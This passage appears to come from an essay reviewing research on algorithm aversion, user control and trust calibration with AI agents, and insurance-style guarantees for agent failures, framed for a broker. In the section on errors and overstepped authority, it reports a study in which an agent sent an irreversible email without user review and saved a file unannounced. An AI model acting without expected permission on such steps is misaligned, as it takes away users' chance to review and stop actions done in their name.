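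Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, found a similar effect with share prices. They had 157 German students forecast a share price in ten rounds and paid them more for smaller errors. Each student decided once, at the start, whether to rely on their own forecasts or a computer's.

| Influence over the computer | Chose the computer |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
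| Adjust each forecast by up to €5 | 69% |
| Set how much weight it gives to market sentiment | 58% |

The average share price was about €100, so the permitted adjustment was around 5%, and students used less than half of it. Only the increase from 44% to 69% was statistically significant. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want the final say over the result, and that influence over the inputs is less effective. But with about 52 students per group, the difference between 69% and 58% could easily be due to chance, so it is too early to tell brokers that customers care more about editing an order than about choosing a strategy.

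In both studies, relying on the algorithm was usually the better choice. Students who used the computer's forecasts earned about €10, compared with €8.94 for those who used their own, and the students' adjustments barely changed the computer's accuracy. Giving participants control therefore brought their reliance on the algorithm closer to the level its accuracy justified, but this may have happened only because they had been relying on it too little. Neither study gave participants a bad algorithm they could adjust, so the experiments can't show whether control helps people tell good algorithms from bad ones.

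Another experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* gives some reason to doubt that the power to intervene helps people calibrate their trust. The researchers assigned 818 people either to use a model's forecasts unchanged or to adjust them, then told them how large their errors had been. Those who couldn't adjust the forecasts became significantly less satisfied and less confident, while those who could did not, even though their forecasts were no more accurate. The people who could adjust were also more likely to choose the unaltered model for the next round (30% against 12%).

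Dietvorst and colleagues reasonably count this as a benefit, since it kept people using a model that outperformed them. The same tolerance would keep people invested for longer with an agent that trades badly. Gubaydullina and colleagues propose studying whether the illusion of control alone would reduce algorithm aversion. If it did, a broker could probably increase deposits by giving customers a slider that has no effect on the agent's trades.

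### Supervising an agent step by step

A better test of calibration needs an agent that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people use such an agent for six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and repaying a credit card. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out one step at a time in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

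| Task | Watch only | Correct actions | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Repay credit card | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book TV repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The figures are the share of attempts that ended correctly. User involvement made no significant difference on average, because it helped with some tasks and hurt others. In the currency task, the agent's plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one unless the user split the step, which few did. In the trip task, the plan was fine but the agent tended to pick the wrong itinerary, and users who reviewed its actions sometimes caught the mistake. In the alarm task, the plan was perfect at the start,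 but some users introduced errors when they changed it.

Editing is therefore worth offering only if enough plans are broken. Suppose it fixes 12 of every 100 broken plans and spoils 6 of every 100 sound ones, roughly the rates in the currency task and the three tasks with sound plans, respectively. Editing then improves results only when more than a third of plans are broken. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an outdated model, and a current one would write far fewer broken plans. Letting users rewrite a good agent's plans could easily make the results worse, though users may still want to veto a plan they dislike.

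He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted the plan and, later, whether they trusted the result. They counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a correct plan or result, or distrusted a flawed one. About 50% of judgments of plans were calibrated, whether or not participants could edit the plan. About 65% of judgments of results were calibrated, regardless of how involved participants were. People more inclined to trust automation in general were slightly worse at judging the results.

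The measure is sometimes too strict. Anyone who trusted the credit card plan counted as miscalibrated because the plan had a flaw, even though the agent working alone still completed that task 78% of the time. The currency task is better evidence of over-trust, because the unedited plan failed every time and at least 80% of those who couldn't edit it trusted it. He and colleagues suspect that the tidy, numbered steps made flawed plans look convincing.

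Supervising the agent also made the tasks more demanding, and people who took part in planning or execution felt less confident about that stage. Lower confidence might have been useful if it had been limited to the faulty plans, but the calibration scores don't show that it was. Participants earned only 5 pence for each good plan or correct result, so people would presumably check more carefully when moving $12,000 of their own money to a credit card.

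### Errors and overstepped authority

Users may also want control for reasons mostly unrelated to catching errors. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. After each task, students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several measures.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
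|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students called this the risky part. Most thought the email was adequate. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without permission rather than that it made a mistake. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file without telling them, although the schedule was useful.

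The study makes a good case that people can object to an action they consider competent. But the email also had the lowest success rating, so students may have regretted its quality as well as the lack of review, and the study can't separate the two. The agent had arguably stayed within its authority, because the task was to send the email. One student admitted having told it to do so but still expected a chance to review the text. The students objected to the absence of a confirmation step that they had taken for granted.

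Stakes alone don't seem to explain when people want an agent to ask for approval. Submitting the wrong assignment could hurt a student's grade, yet students were content to let the agent check the files, since they could still look for themselves before submitting. They wanted to approve the email, which went to somebody else and couldn't be recalled. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the combination of these two features creates the demand for approval, but acknowledge that the tasks differed in other ways. Every student also did the tasks in the same order.

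If the pattern holds for money, customers will care more about approving a transfer to a stranger than a purchase of an index fund, which they can sell the next day. Limiting confirmations this way would be sensible, because a user who approves two payments a week is more likely to read each request than one who also approves 40 trades. But the size of the order matters too, because an index fund bought with the rent money could fall before the rent is due.

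### Written instructions and observed choices

Controls can stop an agent from doing what its user forbids, but most decisions fall within the limits, where the agent has to work out what the user wants. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared two ways for users to tell an AI what they want. The study analyzed 267 Americans who chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a sure sum and a gamble for a larger one, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 saw only a person's choices, and another saw only the instructions. Both then predicted what that person would choose in 13 new pairs.

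The copy that saw the choices predicted correctly 74% of the time, and the copy that saw the instructions 71%. An AI that knew nothing about the person got 65%, so both methods helped a little. Over 13 decisions, these rates amount to about 9.6, 9.2 and 8.5 correct predictions. Two well-chosen examples were enough to match the written instructions. When the AI itself wrote a description from someone's choices, a copy that read only this description reached 73%, which suggests that the weakness was in how people wrote their instructions.

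People were poor judges of which method worked better for them. They could pick one of the two copies, which ran on the same model, to act on their behalf. Among those for whom the copies differed in accuracy, 56% picked the better one, which isn't significantly more than chance. Most people chose the copy they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong, so their trust in the two agents was miscalibrated.

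A broker could use the finding by asking a new customer a few concrete questions, such as whether they would accept an even chance of losing $200 for an even chance of gaining $300. The answers would complement an instruction like "moderate risk", which two people can understand very differently. However, the experiment used small gambles with known odds, and investors rarely know the odds.

Past choices are also a bad guide when people want to change their behavior. Someone who has lost money on options and writes "no more options" doesn't want the agent to learn from last year's trades. When written instructions conflicted with past choices, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Those conflicts were about tastes rather than firm prohibitions, and newer models may behave differently. Still, users are safer if the account software blocks options trades than if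 they rely on an instruction in the prompt.

### Guarantees against failure

A different approach is to let the agent fail and repay the user. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose the Agentic Risk Standard, which borrows from insurance and construction bonds. Two of the team work at t54.ai, the company that publishes the standard's code. A job that needs the user's money up front, such as a currency exchange or a trade, would run like this:

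1. The user and the agent's provider sign an agreement that defines success, the fee and the deadline.
2. The user pays the fee into escrow, where neither side can take it until an evaluator has judged the outcome.
3. An underwriter estimates the risk of failure and quotes a premium. It may also require the provider to put up collateral.
4. The agent receives the money, does the job and submits evidence, such as a bank receipt.
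5. If the evaluator finds a failure that the agreement covers, the underwriter repays the user's loss up to an agreed limit.

If the user declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, the job goes ahead only if the user explicitly accepts the whole risk.

In the paper's simple pricing model, the premium is

p(1 − c)M(1 + λ),

where p is the estimated chance of failure, c is the share of the money that collateral covers, M is the amount at stake, and λ is a markup for costs and profit. For $1,000 with a 2% chance of failure, 10% collateral and a 20% markup, the premium is $21.60.

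A premium could improve calibration because, unlike a general warning, it varies with the agent, and because the underwriter loses money if it underestimates the risk. But customers would also have to see the collateral, since comparing premiums alone could lead them to pick the worse agent. An agent with a 60% chance of failure and 99% collateral would have a premium of only $7.20, because the underwriter would have little left to lose.

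Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. With no markup, 45% of users bought cover and users' average losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. With a markup of 100%, the underwriter stayed solvent, but only 13% of users bought cover and losses fell by 24%. If the underwriter missed every risky job, cover became cheap and 82% of users bought it, but the underwriter lost far more. High uptake would therefore be poor evidence that a guarantee is sound. The numbers are illustrative and come from simulated users who judge risk from 100 past jobs, which is more evidence than most customers have.

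The simulation also keeps each agent's chance of failure the same whether or not the user is insured, so it can't show whether insurance makes people careless. There is good reason to expect that it would. In the earlier example, checking an order took 33 cents' worth of time and was worth $1.20, because it had a 0.3% chance of catching a $400 error. If a guarantee repays 90% of the loss, the same check is worth only 12 cents to the user, who would sensibly stop making it. The errors would continue, and everyone's premiums would rise to pay for them. The check would stay worthwhile if the user bore at least $110 of each $400 loss.

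Compensation also replaces only part of the trust a principal needs. Someone with full cover can worry less about the agent, but has to trust the underwriter to stay solvent and the evaluator to recognize a failure. A failure is fairly easy to recognize when the agent sends money to the wrong account, but much harder when a trade loses money, because the evaluator has to decide whether the agent disobeyed, judged badly or was unlucky. An underwriter that repaid every losing trade would encourage customers to take as much risk as possible.

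Hua and colleagues leave it to others to estimate how likely and how large the losses are. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to estimate insurable losses from an agent's observed behavior, its setting and how much the customer has at stake. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes certifying agents against a common standard so that insurers can approve cover faster, and notes that a lapsed certificate could give an insurer grounds to refuse a claim. A customer who had stopped checking trades because of the guarantee might learn of the lapse only after a loss.
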